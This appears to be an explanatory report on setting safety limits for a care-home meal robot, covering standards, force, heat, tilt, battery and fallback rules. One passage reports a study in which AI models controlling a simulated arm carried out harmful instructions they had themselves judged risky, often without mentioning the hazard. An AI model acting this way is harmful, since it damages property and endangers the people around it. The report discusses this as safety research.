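Speed limits do not protect a resident from the wrong medicine. The meal robot may not enter the medicine room, but a hurried nurse could still put a cup of tablets on a tray. At 120 deliveries a day, a robot that goes to the wrong resident once in 1,000 deliveries makes about 44 wrong deliveries a year. If it also reads a wristband, and this second check misses one wrong tray in 100, the number falls to about one every two years. The home might accept that rate for rice pudding but not for heart tablets. The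 calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently. If both rely on a room list that nobody updated after two residents swapped rooms, the second check will not catch the error. A fixed limit that forbids medicines on the trays, with a kitchen check before the robot leaves, is simpler and safer.

Fright is the hardest of these harms to quantify. A resident who finds a robot behind her may step back, lose her balance and fall without the robot logging any contact. A resident with dementia may fear the robot every day and stop eating in her room. ISO's 2024 draft has a clause on mental stress and covers people's awareness of robots separately. There is less research on fright than on collisions. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, although those on social questions showed that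 people's trust and sense of safety also matter.

No table sets limits on how much a robot may frighten people, so a care home has to start from cautious guesses. The robot might approach only from the front and slow to 0.3 m/s within two metres of a resident. Carers can note when residents flinch, refuse a tray or ask for the robot to stay away. These notes are as much evidence for revising the rules as a count of collisions is.

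### Which safety standard applies

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the complete installation around it. The new edition includes the requirements for people and robots that share a workspace, which were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. It also divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, adds a test for the maximum force of an arm in the lower class, and adds cybersecurity requirements, according to ANSI's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*. A US version followed in September 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards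 address industrial robot safety* (2025).

DIN's *Robotics*, a project page of the German standards body, describes ISO 10218 as covering industrial environments only, so it is not a standard for care homes. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an April 2026 working draft on what industrial and service robots have in common, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Service robots, by contrast, may work with people of "any age or ability".

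The industrial rules rely on a factory's ability to choose and train the people near the robot, which a care home lacks. ANSI notes that the safety principles are useful for other robots, so the home can use both formulas, but it cannot treat the factory's numbers as proof that its own robot is safe.

The standard meant for the meal robot is ISO 13482. As of mid-2026, the edition to use was still the one from 2014, which covers "personal care robots". Its replacement will cover service robots in general. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and in June 2026 its page still showed the draft in the approval phase. CEN (2026), the European Committee for Standardization, did not include the new edition in its lists of European standards for June or July 2026. A webinar notice, Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to an "updated EN ISO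 13482:2026", but a testing company's advertisement does not establish that ISO has published it.

The 2024 draft shows what will probably change in the final text. ISO reorganised the requirements, removed the clauses on robots that carry people, and expanded those on wearable robots. It added clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and riding in lifts. The clause on lifts matters to the meal robot, which crosses a lift sill several times a day. The draft also has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions.

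Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, finds the revision too weak. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee objects that it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement that would deal with the complexities of people and robots working together. The definitions in the 2024 draft partly support the objection about limits. They define an "allowed contact" as any contact the manufacturer permits, and a "hazardous speed" as one that creates an unacceptable risk, without giving a figure. The complaint about testing is too broad, because the draft's annexes give example methods for evaluating braking distance and lift boarding. Enforcement is more a matter for the law than for a voluntary standard.

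Even so, whoever deploys the meal robot will have to choose most of the numerical limits and justify them for the people who live there. Deployers may also get less guidance on protecting property and domestic animals. The 2014 edition covers these where appropriate, according to ISO (2014), but the scope of the 2024 draft is "limited primarily to human safety".

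## Limits that protect equipment and the robot itself

A care home has to work out most of the limits for its surroundings, its medical equipment and the robot itself, because furniture has no equivalent of the pain-threshold tables used for people. A corridor wall can take a push that would crack a picture frame, so the right limit depends on what the robot is touching and whether it can identify the object.

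### Force, weight and forbidden places

A gripper can fail by squeezing too little as well as too much. If two fingers hold an object from the sides, friction has to carry the object's weight, and each finger must press with a force of at least

G = m(g + a)/(2f)

Here m is the object's mass, g is 9.8 m/s², a is the upward acceleration and f is the coefficient of friction between finger and object. Suppose the meal robot lifts a 0.35 kg paper cup of juice, accelerating it at 2 m/s². Each finger must press with 5.2 N if the cup is dry and f is 0.4, or 10.3 N if the cup is wet and f drops to 0.2. A cup that buckles at 8 N is therefore safe to lift only when dry. Lifting it more slowly would not help, because holding the wet cup motionless takes 8.6 N per finger. The rule for cups must include a minimum force, a maximum force and an instruction for the robot to call a carer when the minimum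 exceeds the maximum.

The payload limit depends on how far the arm reaches. If the shoulder motor is rated for 30 N·m and the arm's 6 kg of moving parts are centred halfway along its 0.7 m length, holding up the arm alone takes about 21 N·m when it is fully extended, which leaves enough torque for 1.4 kg. With the arm folded to half its length, the limit rises to 5.7 kg. A robot that picks up a 2 kg tray close to its body and then reaches across a bed with it may drop it on the way.

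A robot arm can weigh a load by lifting it a centimetre, which is more reliable than asking an AI model to judge the weight from a picture. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, gave models written limits, such as 10 kg per arm, and asked them to point to the objects in an image that met those limits. The models of September 2025 broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and the best ones were weakest on limits set by the gripper's shape and type. Newer models are better at this, and Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report significant gains for Google's robot model in following physical constraints.

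Forbidden zones keep the robot away from things it should not approach at all. Some are fixed on the map, such as the top of the stairs. Others have to move with an object, such as a half-metre circle around a feeding pump on wheels, and work only while the robot can locate that object. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot-control models, combines such zones with a limit on contact force. It sets a minimum clearance to fragile objects and boundaries near table edges.

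Doors and lifts need limits on force and on time. The meal robot can learn how much force a given door normally takes and stop pushing if the force rises well above that, because a walking frame may be leaning against the other side. It should never hold a lift door open with its body. Limits are harder to set for valves because the damage happens elsewhere. The same wrist movement that cools one bedroom by turning a radiator valve could shut off the oxygen supply or the sprinklers on another valve. A sensible starting rule is to let the robot turn only the valves that the building manager has listed. Tools need a similar list, because a metal scraper can scratch a varnished table at a force that is safe with a cloth.

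Many of these hazards have nothing to do with delivering lunch, so an analysis of the delivery task can miss them. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues found this gap in earlier studies of service robots (*Environmental Hazard Analysis*, 2014). The published analysis of a robot that helps people stand and walk, for example, listed no hazards from unrelated objects in the room. Their own method adds prompts about features of the surroundings that play no part in the robot's task. In the care home, somebody could walk the route with these prompts and list the fish tank, the trailing oxygen tube and the fire door before the robot reaches them.

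### Turning knowledge of objects into motion limits

A robot may be allowed to carry a cup of water over an empty table but not over a laptop. The cup touches nothing in either case, so a rule against collisions would permit both. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a safety filter that distinguishes the two cases. A safety filter is software that checks each proposed motion and alters or blocks any that would break a limit.

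The system combines 50 to 200 colour-and-depth images into a three-dimensional map and labels the objects in it. It then asks GPT-4o, a large language model, several times about each pair of held object and nearby object, and takes the majority answer. The answers produce three kinds of limit. The first forbids a spatial relationship, such as water above a laptop, the second calls for caution near an object, and the third restricts rotation so that the cup stays upright.

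To forbid the space above the laptop, the software copies the laptop's outline upwards beyond the arm's reach and wraps the whole volume in a smooth surface. A function h is zero on this surface and positive outside it. The filter then chooses the joint speeds closest to the operator's command for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is negative when the gripper approaches the forbidden volume, and α(h) limits how fast it may approach. Because α(0) = 0, the gripper must stop at the surface. For one cautious case, Brunke and colleagues replaced α(h) = h² with h²/4, which cuts the permitted rate of approach at any given point to a quarter. The rotation limit is weaker because it is a penalty in the calculation, so the filter can tilt the cup slightly if no other motion is possible.

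People steered a real robot arm through 40 runs with each kind of filter. For four of the set-ups, the table gives the average share of time the arm broke at least one limit.

| Held object and scene | No filter | Filter for collisions and joint limits only | Filter with object knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
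| Lit candle, laptop and books | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |

The zeros show only that the arm obeyed the limits the system had generated. Brunke and colleagues tested separately whether the system generated the limits it needed, using more than 50 known limits. The language model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the limits it proposed were correct. In a care home, needless limits are better than missing ones, but a robot with four needless limits for every six correct ones may find no way to put down a cup. Nothing in the test scenes moved except the object in the gripper, whereas a resident may slide a tablet computer under the cup while the robot is moving.

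Later work relies less on prepared maps. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding* (2026) describes a system that infers limits from the robot's camera images using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. The system needs no prior list of rules or map. Its safety guarantees are probabilistic because it may infer the wrong limits or misjudge where an object is. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes the limit as a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid a named obstacle, and measures the smallest distance from that obstacle to the whole arm and anything it is holding. Including the held object matters because a long ladle can hit a vase that the gripper would clear. The tests took place in simulation, with blocks and simple wiping tasks.

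Whether an action is safe often depends on an object's condition as well as what the object is. A robot can safely put a cold pan on a plastic tablecloth but not a hot one, and an ordinary camera may not show the difference. *CAPSafe* (2026), a test set for household robots, makes the safety of an action depend on properties such as material, temperature and cleanliness. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs scenes in which the same movement is safe with one set of objects and hazardous with another.

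A robot arm needs limits even when a capable AI model controls it, because the model may carry out an instruction that it would call risky if asked. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general-purpose models in 91 simulated household scenes where carrying out the instruction would always cause harm. When asked directly, ten of the models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. When they controlled the arm, the twelve models together refused in 27.3% of runs and caused harm in 37.4%. The best two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, still caused harm in about a quarter.

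The models refused only 18.9% of the tasks that would damage property, such as putting a hot pan on a laptop. In the harmful runs where no living being was at risk, they failed to mention the hazard 70% of the time, compared with 15–17% when a baby or kitten was in danger. The simulator recorded dangerous arrangements, not actual breakage. The instructions to the models did not mention safety, so a better prompt might help.

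The gap between judging and acting supports the design of Brunke and colleagues, in which the software assesses safety in a separate step and turns the answer into a limit that the controller cannot override. But the 87% figure covers only hazardous instructions, so it does not show how often the same models would object to harmless ones.

### Damage that money can repair, and damage it cannot

Process plants, such as refineries, have long had to protect both workers and expensive machinery. Their engineers use safety integrity levels, which grade how reliably a protective function must work. A level 1 function may fail in at most one of every 10 emergencies, a level 2 function in one of 100, and a level 3 function in one of 1,000. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guidance on choosing these levels, *Functional safety* (IEC, 2016), covers the protection of people and the environment,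 and engineers may also apply it to assets. Its contents list shows separate clauses for environmental damage, asset loss, and functions whose failure would cause more than one type of loss.

Grading assets separately lets an operator weigh the cost of protecting them against the losses it prevents. Suppose the meal robot would hit a feeding pump ten times a year if nothing stopped it, and a pump costs £1,500. A level 1 stop allows one broken pump a year. A level 2 stop reduces the expected loss to £150 a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than £1,350 a year more than level 1. Level 3 would save only another £135. But if the pump is feeding a resident at the time, the risk to her may require level 3 whatever the pump costs. The home should therefore assess each kind of loss and build the stop to the highest level any of them requires.

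Financial losses are not always easy to rank either. A 2015 talk, IET's *Functional safety concepts applied to asset protection in oil and gas* (2016), listed ranking large losses from stopped production as a particular challenge. Similarly, a broken lift in the care home may cost little to repair but strand people on the upper floor for two days.

The calculation fails for damage that nobody can undo. Residents sometimes wrap their dentures or hearing aids in a napkin and leave them on the lunch tray. If the meal robot empties that tray into a waste grinder, replacing them may take weeks, and a wedding ring or a letter cannot be replaced. As with hot soup, a carer who only watched would step in too late. The home also cannot find the right limit by letting the robot make mistakes and correcting it, as it can with scuffed skirting boards. Irreversible actions therefore need approval beforehand,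 even when the object is cheap and the chance of error is small.

The home could set the surroundings part of its envelope by how hard the damage is to undo:

| Worst likely damage | Example | Permitted levels |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can put it right in minutes | Water on a tiled floor | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| The home can replace it within days | A plate or a bedside lamp | {0, 1, 2, 3}, with force and clearance limits |
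| Replacement is possible, but an important service stops | The lift or a feeding pump | {0, 1, 2} |
| Nobody can restore it | Emptying a tray that may hold a keepsake | {0, 1} |

The robot can often move an action up this table. For example, it can do the whole job alone if it puts the tray on a rack for a carer to check instead of emptying the tray itself.

### What makers of home robots exclude

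Manufacturers also restrict what their robots may handle. The product page for *NEO*, 1X's 30 kg humanoid home robot, lists an arm payload of about 8 kg, a carrying capacity of 25 kg and a lifting capacity of 70 kg. A buyer who remembered only the largest figure could easily overload an arm. The hands can go under water, but the body is only splash-proof, so the robot can wash dishes but not stand under a shower.

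NEO also cannot pick up things that are too heavy, hot or sharp, according to 1X's chief executive, cited in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Owners can bar the robot from parts of the home. NEO's hands are fairly advanced, with touch sensors and force control, as *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) notes, but the robot still lacks the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require.

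The ban on sharp objects is the hardest of the three exclusions to enforce. The arm can measure weight and an infrared sensor can measure surface temperature, but the robot usually has to infer sharpness from an object's appearance, so it would probably miss a knife under a napkin. The care home also can't copy the list unchanged, because its meal robot's job is to carry hot food. It needs the locked lids and the maximum soup temperature instead of a ban on hot objects. It can still ban knives with little inconvenience if a carer lays the cutlery.

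### Limits on torque, heat and tilt

Each joint motor has a rated torque, which it can supply continuously, and a higher peak torque, which it can supply only briefly. Frequent use of peak torque wears out the joint. 1X says the tendons that drive NEO's joints last 2 million cycles under normal load and 100,000 at three times that load. A rule that permits peak torque should also limit how often the robot uses it.

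Heat limits how long the robot can hold a load. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat it produces to the square of the current. At r times the rated torque, a motor that starts cold reaches its temperature limit after about

t = −T ln(1 − 1/r²)

where T is the time constant, a measure of how slowly the motor warms up. If T is ten minutes, the meal robot can hold a tray at 1.5 times the rated torque for about six minutes, and at twice the rated torque for less than three. This matters when a resident dozes off while the robot is holding out her lunch. If the motor cuts out to protect itself, the tray ends up in her lap, so the robot should set it down well before then.

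Tilt limits depend on the load and on how hard the robot brakes. A robot with a base 0.5 m long and its centre of mass in the middle, 0.5 m above the floor, tips at 26.6 degrees. Braking at 2 m/s² while driving down a wheelchair ramp with a slope of 1 in 12 is equivalent to a tilt of 16 degrees, which leaves a comfortable margin. Adding 15 kg of trays on a shelf 1.2 m high raises the centre of mass to 0.64 m and lowers the tipping angle to 21 degrees. A rear wheel on a 2 cm ridge reduces the margin by about two more degrees. The home can restore the margin by loading the bottom shelf first or by lowering the speed on ramps so that the robot can brake more gently.

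A wheeled robot can fall down a staircase even at low speed, so a speed limit is not enough. The robot needs a forbidden zone on its map at the top step and a sensor that detects the drop, preferably with a physical barrier as well, because the forbidden zone won't protect the robot if it misjudges its own position.

### A battery rule for the meal robot

The meal robot must always keep enough charge to reach its dock. Suppose it has a 600 Wh battery, uses 150 W while driving or serving and 90 W while waiting, and averages 0.5 m/s in a corridor with people in it. The farthest bedroom is 150 m from both the dock and the kitchen.

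| Need | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from the farthest room to the dock | 150 m takes 5 min at 150 W | 12.5 Wh |
| Detour if the route is blocked | another 150 m | 12.5 Wh |
| Wait for residents or the lift | 10 min at 90 W | 15 Wh |
| Error in the battery gauge | 3% of 600 Wh | 18 Wh |
| **Reserve for getting home** | | **58 Wh (9.7%)** |
| Drive from the kitchen to the farthest room | 5 min at 150 W | 12.5 Wh |
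| Serve the meal | 5 min at 150 W | 12.5 Wh |
| **Charge needed to start a delivery** | | **83 Wh (13.8%)** |

The home's rule against starting a delivery below 15% charge therefore leaves a small margin, and a robot already making one should head for the dock at about 10%. The detour and the wait account for nearly half of the reserve, so a rule that covered only the direct drive would work on most days but strand the robot when a bed blocked the corridor.

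The 15% minimum charge for departure becomes unsafe as the battery ages. When the battery can hold only 420 Wh, the rule would let the robot leave with 63 Wh, but the same delivery requires 78 Wh. The software should store the limit in watt-hours and update the battery's capacity from measurements. Engineers should also recalculate the limit for other machines. For example, NEO's 842 Wh battery lasts four hours, according to 1X, an average draw of about 210 W.

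### Reducing the damage from falls

A humanoid robot falls if its balance control fails, and a fall can destroy sensors and motors. Unlike a person, it cannot use an arm to protect its head without serious consequences. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that breaking any one part of a commercial robot puts it out of service until somebody repairs it.

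In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a program that takes over when a fall has become unavoidable. One network monitors the joints and the tilt of the pelvis for signs of a fall. Another then moves the body to soften the landing. During training, contact with the head or hands counted 1,000 times as heavily as contact with the shins, and contact with the torso or thighs counted half as much. The robot learned to lower its pelvis, brace with its elbows and turn its hands away from the floor.

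In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 1,279 N, which is 68.3% lower than the 4,036 N recorded when the walking program kept running. Peak joint torque fell by 78.4%. Contact force was 59% lower than with joints that merely resist movement, which is a fairer comparison. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, Meng and colleagues measured impulse, which is force added up over time, and found it was 22.1% lower than with the same resisting joints. Peak impulse fell by 18% in simulation, so the simulation and the real robot agree fairly well on impulse, but the larger reductions in force and torque were measured only in simulation.

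The fall detector gave 0.41 s of warning on average and wrongly classified 0.06% of stable moments as falls. At 50 checks a second, that error rate would produce a false alarm every 33 seconds on average. The simulated robots were being pushed and tripped, so ordinary walking should cause far fewer false alarms, and controlled pushes of the real robot caused none. A care home would still want months of ordinary walking without a false alarm, because each one could make a robot fall among residents.

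Switching off the motors is a poor alternative. In tests of the policy from *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), also designed for the G1, going limp produced the highest accelerations and joint forces of all the methods compared. Padding helps and needs no advance warning. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that a PM01 humanoid with soft protectors completed more than thirty falls in a row without visible damage. The protectors reduced the area of its surface under more than 10 MPa of pressure from 674.8 to 142.6 cm².

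SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes stairs, where a fall does the most damage. Its training also accounted only for forces on the robot, so an elbow thrown out to protect the head could hit a resident standing nearby. The home would therefore have to keep people out of reach of a falling humanoid, even one that falls well.

### When damage becomes a danger to people

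Damage to property can injure people, sometimes long after the robot has left. A wheel that crushes an oxygen tube harms the resident who depends on the oxygen. A chipped plate can cut someone's hand, and a bent fire door may fail to close months later and let smoke into the bedrooms.

Damage to the robot can undermine the limits that protect people. If worn brakes lengthen the meal robot's stopping time at 0.8 m/s from 0.4 s to 0.6 s, the protective distance grows from 1.24 m to 1.64 m. Software that still uses the old figure will let the robot come 40 cm too close. A knock that tilts the scanner up by two degrees raises its beam by 10 cm at a distance of 3 m, perhaps enough to miss a resident who has fallen to the floor. A dented lithium battery can catch fire some time after the impact.

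The home should therefore treat a hard knock as a safety event even if nobody was nearby. The robot records the impact and makes no more deliveries until someone has tested its brakes, checked the scanner's angle and inspected the battery. A carer also has to check whatever the robot hit.

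## What the robot does when limits conflict or cannot be met

The meal robot's rules conflict when its battery is low, a resident stands between it and its dock, and no carer is free to watch it pass her. Somebody has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, because calculating either limit more precisely would not resolve the conflict.

The usual order of priority is people, then equipment and surroundings, then the robot. In this case the robot calls a carer and waits. If nobody comes, it parks where it blocks neither the corridor nor the handrail and lets its battery run down. As a result, some lunches arrive late and someone has to push the 60 kg robot back to its dock, but it has not passed any resident without someone watching.

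### Asimov's laws and an alternative

The best-known precursor of this order is the three laws in Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. Orders rank second, and the laws do not mention property. If a resident told such a robot to smash the crockery, it would have to obey as long as no one would be hurt.

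In the story, the robot weighs the laws against each other, although their wording suggests a strict ranking. The robot, on Mercury, has a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a pool, and there is danger near the pool. Its makers have strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive. It ends up circling at the distance where the order and the danger balance, which could not happen if one law always overrode the other.

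In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, criticised Asimov's laws as a guide for real robots. Robots cannot always recognise people or work out what they intend, so they cannot reliably follow the first law. Their main objection is that the law makes the robot solely responsible for safety. Legally, though, the robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it.

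They proposed three laws of their own. The first is that people may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the humans working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second is that "a robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles", so the meal robot would leave a bedroom when the resident asks but refer a visitor who asks for tablets to a nurse. The third is that a robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly and obeys the other two laws.

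A robot needs some autonomy to protect itself because a distant operator may react too late. Murphy and Woods compare a robot without it to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. The condition about handing over control is just as important, since abrupt transfers have contributed to failures in other automated systems. If the meal robot brakes at the top of the stairs, it should keep its brakes on while a carer takes the joystick, and show her the drop before it accepts a command to move.

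Their first law also makes the care home's manager responsible for choosing the order of priority and answering for it. The manager must state how much protection people, equipment and the robot each get when the robot cannot protect all three.

### Strict order and weighted costs

A strict priority order works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose h_P(a), h_E(a) and h_R(a) are the expected harms of action a to people, to equipment and surroundings, and to the robot. The robot picks the action with the lowest h_P, uses h_E only to break ties, and uses h_R only to break any ties that remain. A reduction in a lower-priority harm, however large, therefore cannot make up for any increase in a higher-priority one.

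The alternative is to add the harms together and choose the action with the lowest total:

C(a) = w_P·h_P(a) + w_E·h_E(a) + w_R·h_R(a)

The weights w set how much each kind of harm counts. With this method, a large enough reduction in harm to the robot can justify a small extra risk to a person.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats safety constraints as non-negotiable conditions and uses safety preferences to rank the remaining options by relative risk. This leaves open which harms should be handled as constraints and which as preferences.

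Suppose a resident steps out of her room so close to the meal robot that it can't stop in time. It can brake in a straight line and brush her sleeve, steer into a glass cabinet, or swerve into an empty alcove so sharply that it tips over. The figures below are invented.

| Action | Chance of serious injury to a person | Damage to surroundings | Damage to the robot | Weighted cost at £5 million per injury |
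|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brush the sleeve | 10 in a million | £0 | £0 | £50 |
| Hit the cabinet | 2 in a million | £700 | £100 | £810 |
| Tip over | 1 in a million | £0 | £4,000 | £4,005 |

Under the strict order, the robot tips itself over, doing £4,000 of damage to lower a tiny risk of serious injury by nine in a million. Under the weighted sum, it brushes the sleeve instead, unless the home values a serious injury at more than £100 million. Most people would probably agree with the weighted sum here.

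They might not if the resident were turning round on a walking frame, so that the same brush had a 100 in a million chance of causing a bad fall. Its weighted cost would be £500, still less than the cabinet's £810, so the robot would expose her to fifty times as much risk as the cabinet option to save the home £800. The choice also depends heavily on the value placed on an injury, which nobody can measure. At £10 million per injury, the robot would hit the cabinet instead.

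The strict order avoids this, but taken literally it would keep the robot in its dock, because every journey carries some risk to people and no amount of completed work can offset that risk. The rule might still allow some lunch deliveries, since a missed lunch can harm a resident, but it would never allow the robot to collect the empty trays.

A threshold for negligible risk solves this problem. Suppose the home treats any risk of serious injury below 20 in a million as zero. In the original case, all three actions fall below the threshold, and the robot brushes the sleeve because that damages nothing. With the walking frame, brushing is ruled out. Hitting the cabinet and tipping over both count as zero risk to people, so a strict order of priority would make the robot tip over and wreck itself to avoid breaking £700 of glass.

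The household has no good reason to want that, because it can buy replacements for both the cabinet and the robot. It makes more sense to give people strict priority above the threshold and to add up the repair costs below it. The robot would then hit the cabinet, unless it held something irreplaceable or equipment that a resident depended on.

The threshold should apply to the level of risk, because treating small differences in risk as ties can make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose three routes carry risks of 0, 8 and 16 in a million and cost £20, £10 and nothing, respectively, and differences under 10 in a million count as ties. The robot then prefers the £10 route to the £20 route and the free route to the £10 route on cost, but prefers the £20 route to the free route on safety, so no route is best. If any risk below 10 in a million counts as zero instead, the robot takes the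 £10 route, which is the cheaper of the two below the threshold.

Small risks also add up. If the robot faces a forced choice like this once a month, a risk of 20 in a million each time means one serious injury in about 4,000 years. If it passes ten people on each of its 120 daily deliveries, the same risk per pass means almost nine serious injuries a year. The home should therefore set an acceptable yearly total and divide it by the number of occasions to get the limit for each one.

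No robot can estimate such small probabilities reliably in the half-second before a collision, so engineers have to work through the cases in advance and give the robot a short rule, such as braking in a straight line. The low speed limit at open doors prevents most of these choices from arising.

### When stopping is the wrong response

A fallback is the prescribed response when the robot cannot continue within its limits. It is meant to bring the robot to a minimum-risk condition, the least dangerous state it can reach from where it is. For a wheeled robot in an empty corridor, this usually means stopping. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that no response is safe everywhere and lists alternatives such as a controlled retreat, stable support, working with less force, and safely unloading whatever the robot holds.

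A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A Category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down before cutting it, according to the description of safety features for Digit, a humanoid warehouse robot, in Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

Cutting the power usually makes a bolted-down arm safe. On a walking humanoid it can cause a fall more dangerous than the original hazard, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. A simple model shows how little time there is. If the robot's joints lock, it topples roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and its lean grows as

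θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(L/g)

Here θ₀ is the starting lean, L is the height of the centre of mass and g is 9.8 m/s². With L = 0.9 m, τ is 0.3 s and a lean of 2 degrees becomes 30 degrees in about one second, which is too little time for a resident with a walking frame to get out of the way.

A Category 1 stop helps only if the robot ends in a pose it can hold without power. The newer Digit 5 can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting lowers the centre of mass, but it takes time and floor space, and a humanoid that sits down in a doorway obstructs it.

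In his Machine Design article, Nathan Bivans argues that robots should slow down, reroute or pause according to the situation instead of defaulting to an emergency stop. He is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems, so the company stands to gain from more elaborate ones, but the physical argument holds regardless. However, unlike cutting the power, a graded response depends on the robot judging its situation correctly.

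A robot supporting a person cannot simply stop or let go. If it freezes while helping a resident out of a chair, she is left half-standing and may fall, so it should lower her back into the seat. The meal robot never lifts anyone, but a resident who feels dizzy may lean on it. It should then lock its wheels and call a carer, because backing away would remove her support.

With hot soup, the safest response may be to finish the job. If the robot loses its camera image when the bowl is 5 cm above the table, freezing would leave hot liquid in front of the resident until someone comes. Lowering the bowl slowly, using the force sensor in the wrist, is probably safer. If the bowl is still half a metre away, it should go back to the robot's own shelf.

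A robot that stops in a fire exit can endanger people even if it has never been near them. In a doorway 0.9 m wide, a robot 0.5 m wide leaves a 0.4 m gap, which is too narrow for a wheelchair. The robot should check that there is room on the far side before it enters the doorway. Staff also need a way to release its brakes and push it clear if it breaks down there.

These responses must remain available when the robot's ordinary permission disappears. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, urges industrial teams to define approved exit states for when a robot's authorisation is withdrawn. The meal robot, for example, may cross the lift sill only while a carer watches. If she runs off to answer an alarm during the crossing, the robot has no permission to move, even as the doors close on it. The home should let it finish the crossing alone, but only as a fallback. *Towards Trustworthy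 Embodied Intelligence* adds that balance, braking and load support must keep working when the network fails, so the robot cannot depend on a distant server to reach its exit state.

### The five-step ladder

The Levels of Earned Autonomy draft, which Wybe Labs opened for public comment until 30 November 2026, prescribes one sequence for any exception. As Eide and Holt describe it, the robot secures any object it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits for a human. Planning a separate response for every situation would take a lot of work, and staff might not remember them all.

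This works well for ordinary problems. If the meal robot finds no free surface for a tray, it returns the tray to its shelf and says that it cannot deliver the lunch. It then backs into the corridor, messages a carer and waits. Carers can learn the routine in a minute, and the robot does not keep trying to fit the tray onto a crowded surface.

The order looks less suitable if a fire alarm sounds while the robot is in an exit doorway with a tray in its gripper. Suppose it needs 8 seconds to stow the tray, 3 seconds to speak and 7 seconds to back out of the way. Finishing each step before starting the next would clear the exit in 18 seconds, while moving at once and speaking on the way would clear it in 7. If the tray holds a bowl of scalding soup, the robot still has a reason to secure it first, since people will be hurrying past, but a closed lid would let it leave immediately.

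Suppose instead that a resident collapses against the robot as it serves her lunch. The robot is right to secure the soup first, because she could pull it over herself. But under the ladder it then withdraws, which could drop her on the floor, and only afterwards calls for help. With the same timings, the carer gets the message 18 seconds late. The robot could send a brief alert immediately, since a radio message needs neither the arm nor the wheels, and add details later.

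The robot must follow the ladder, and Eide and Holt count it against the robot if a problem resolves by chance without it. Their example requires "fallback integrity" of at least 98% before the meal robot gets more freedom. If this means the share of exceptions in which the robot followed the ladder, a robot that departed from it once in 40 exceptions, with good reason, would score 97.5% and fail. A manufacturer would then have a reason to program the worse response to the fire alarm.

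A care home could keep the ladder as the default and approve a few exceptions in advance, and a robot that followed one would still count as following the ladder. Under these exceptions, the robot would send an alert immediately in any emergency, clear an escape route before stowing a closed tray, and stay put while anyone was leaning on it.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

Most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stands without active control, according to a report on humanoids by IEEE (2025). ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill part of this gap. It covers any robot that stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, and so might fall over if it lost power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance actively. BSI, the British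 standards body, says the project is needed because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these machines, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial environments.

In June 2026 ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft under consultation. It still has to pass two votes, one on the draft international standard and one on the final draft, and each requires approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). On 21 September *Robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) reported that ISO had not published the standard or announced when it would. DIN lists a planned European version, on which work began in January 2026.

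China is also at an early stage. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the country's industry ministry is inviting comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for mandatory national standards, including one on the mechanical safety of humanoids.

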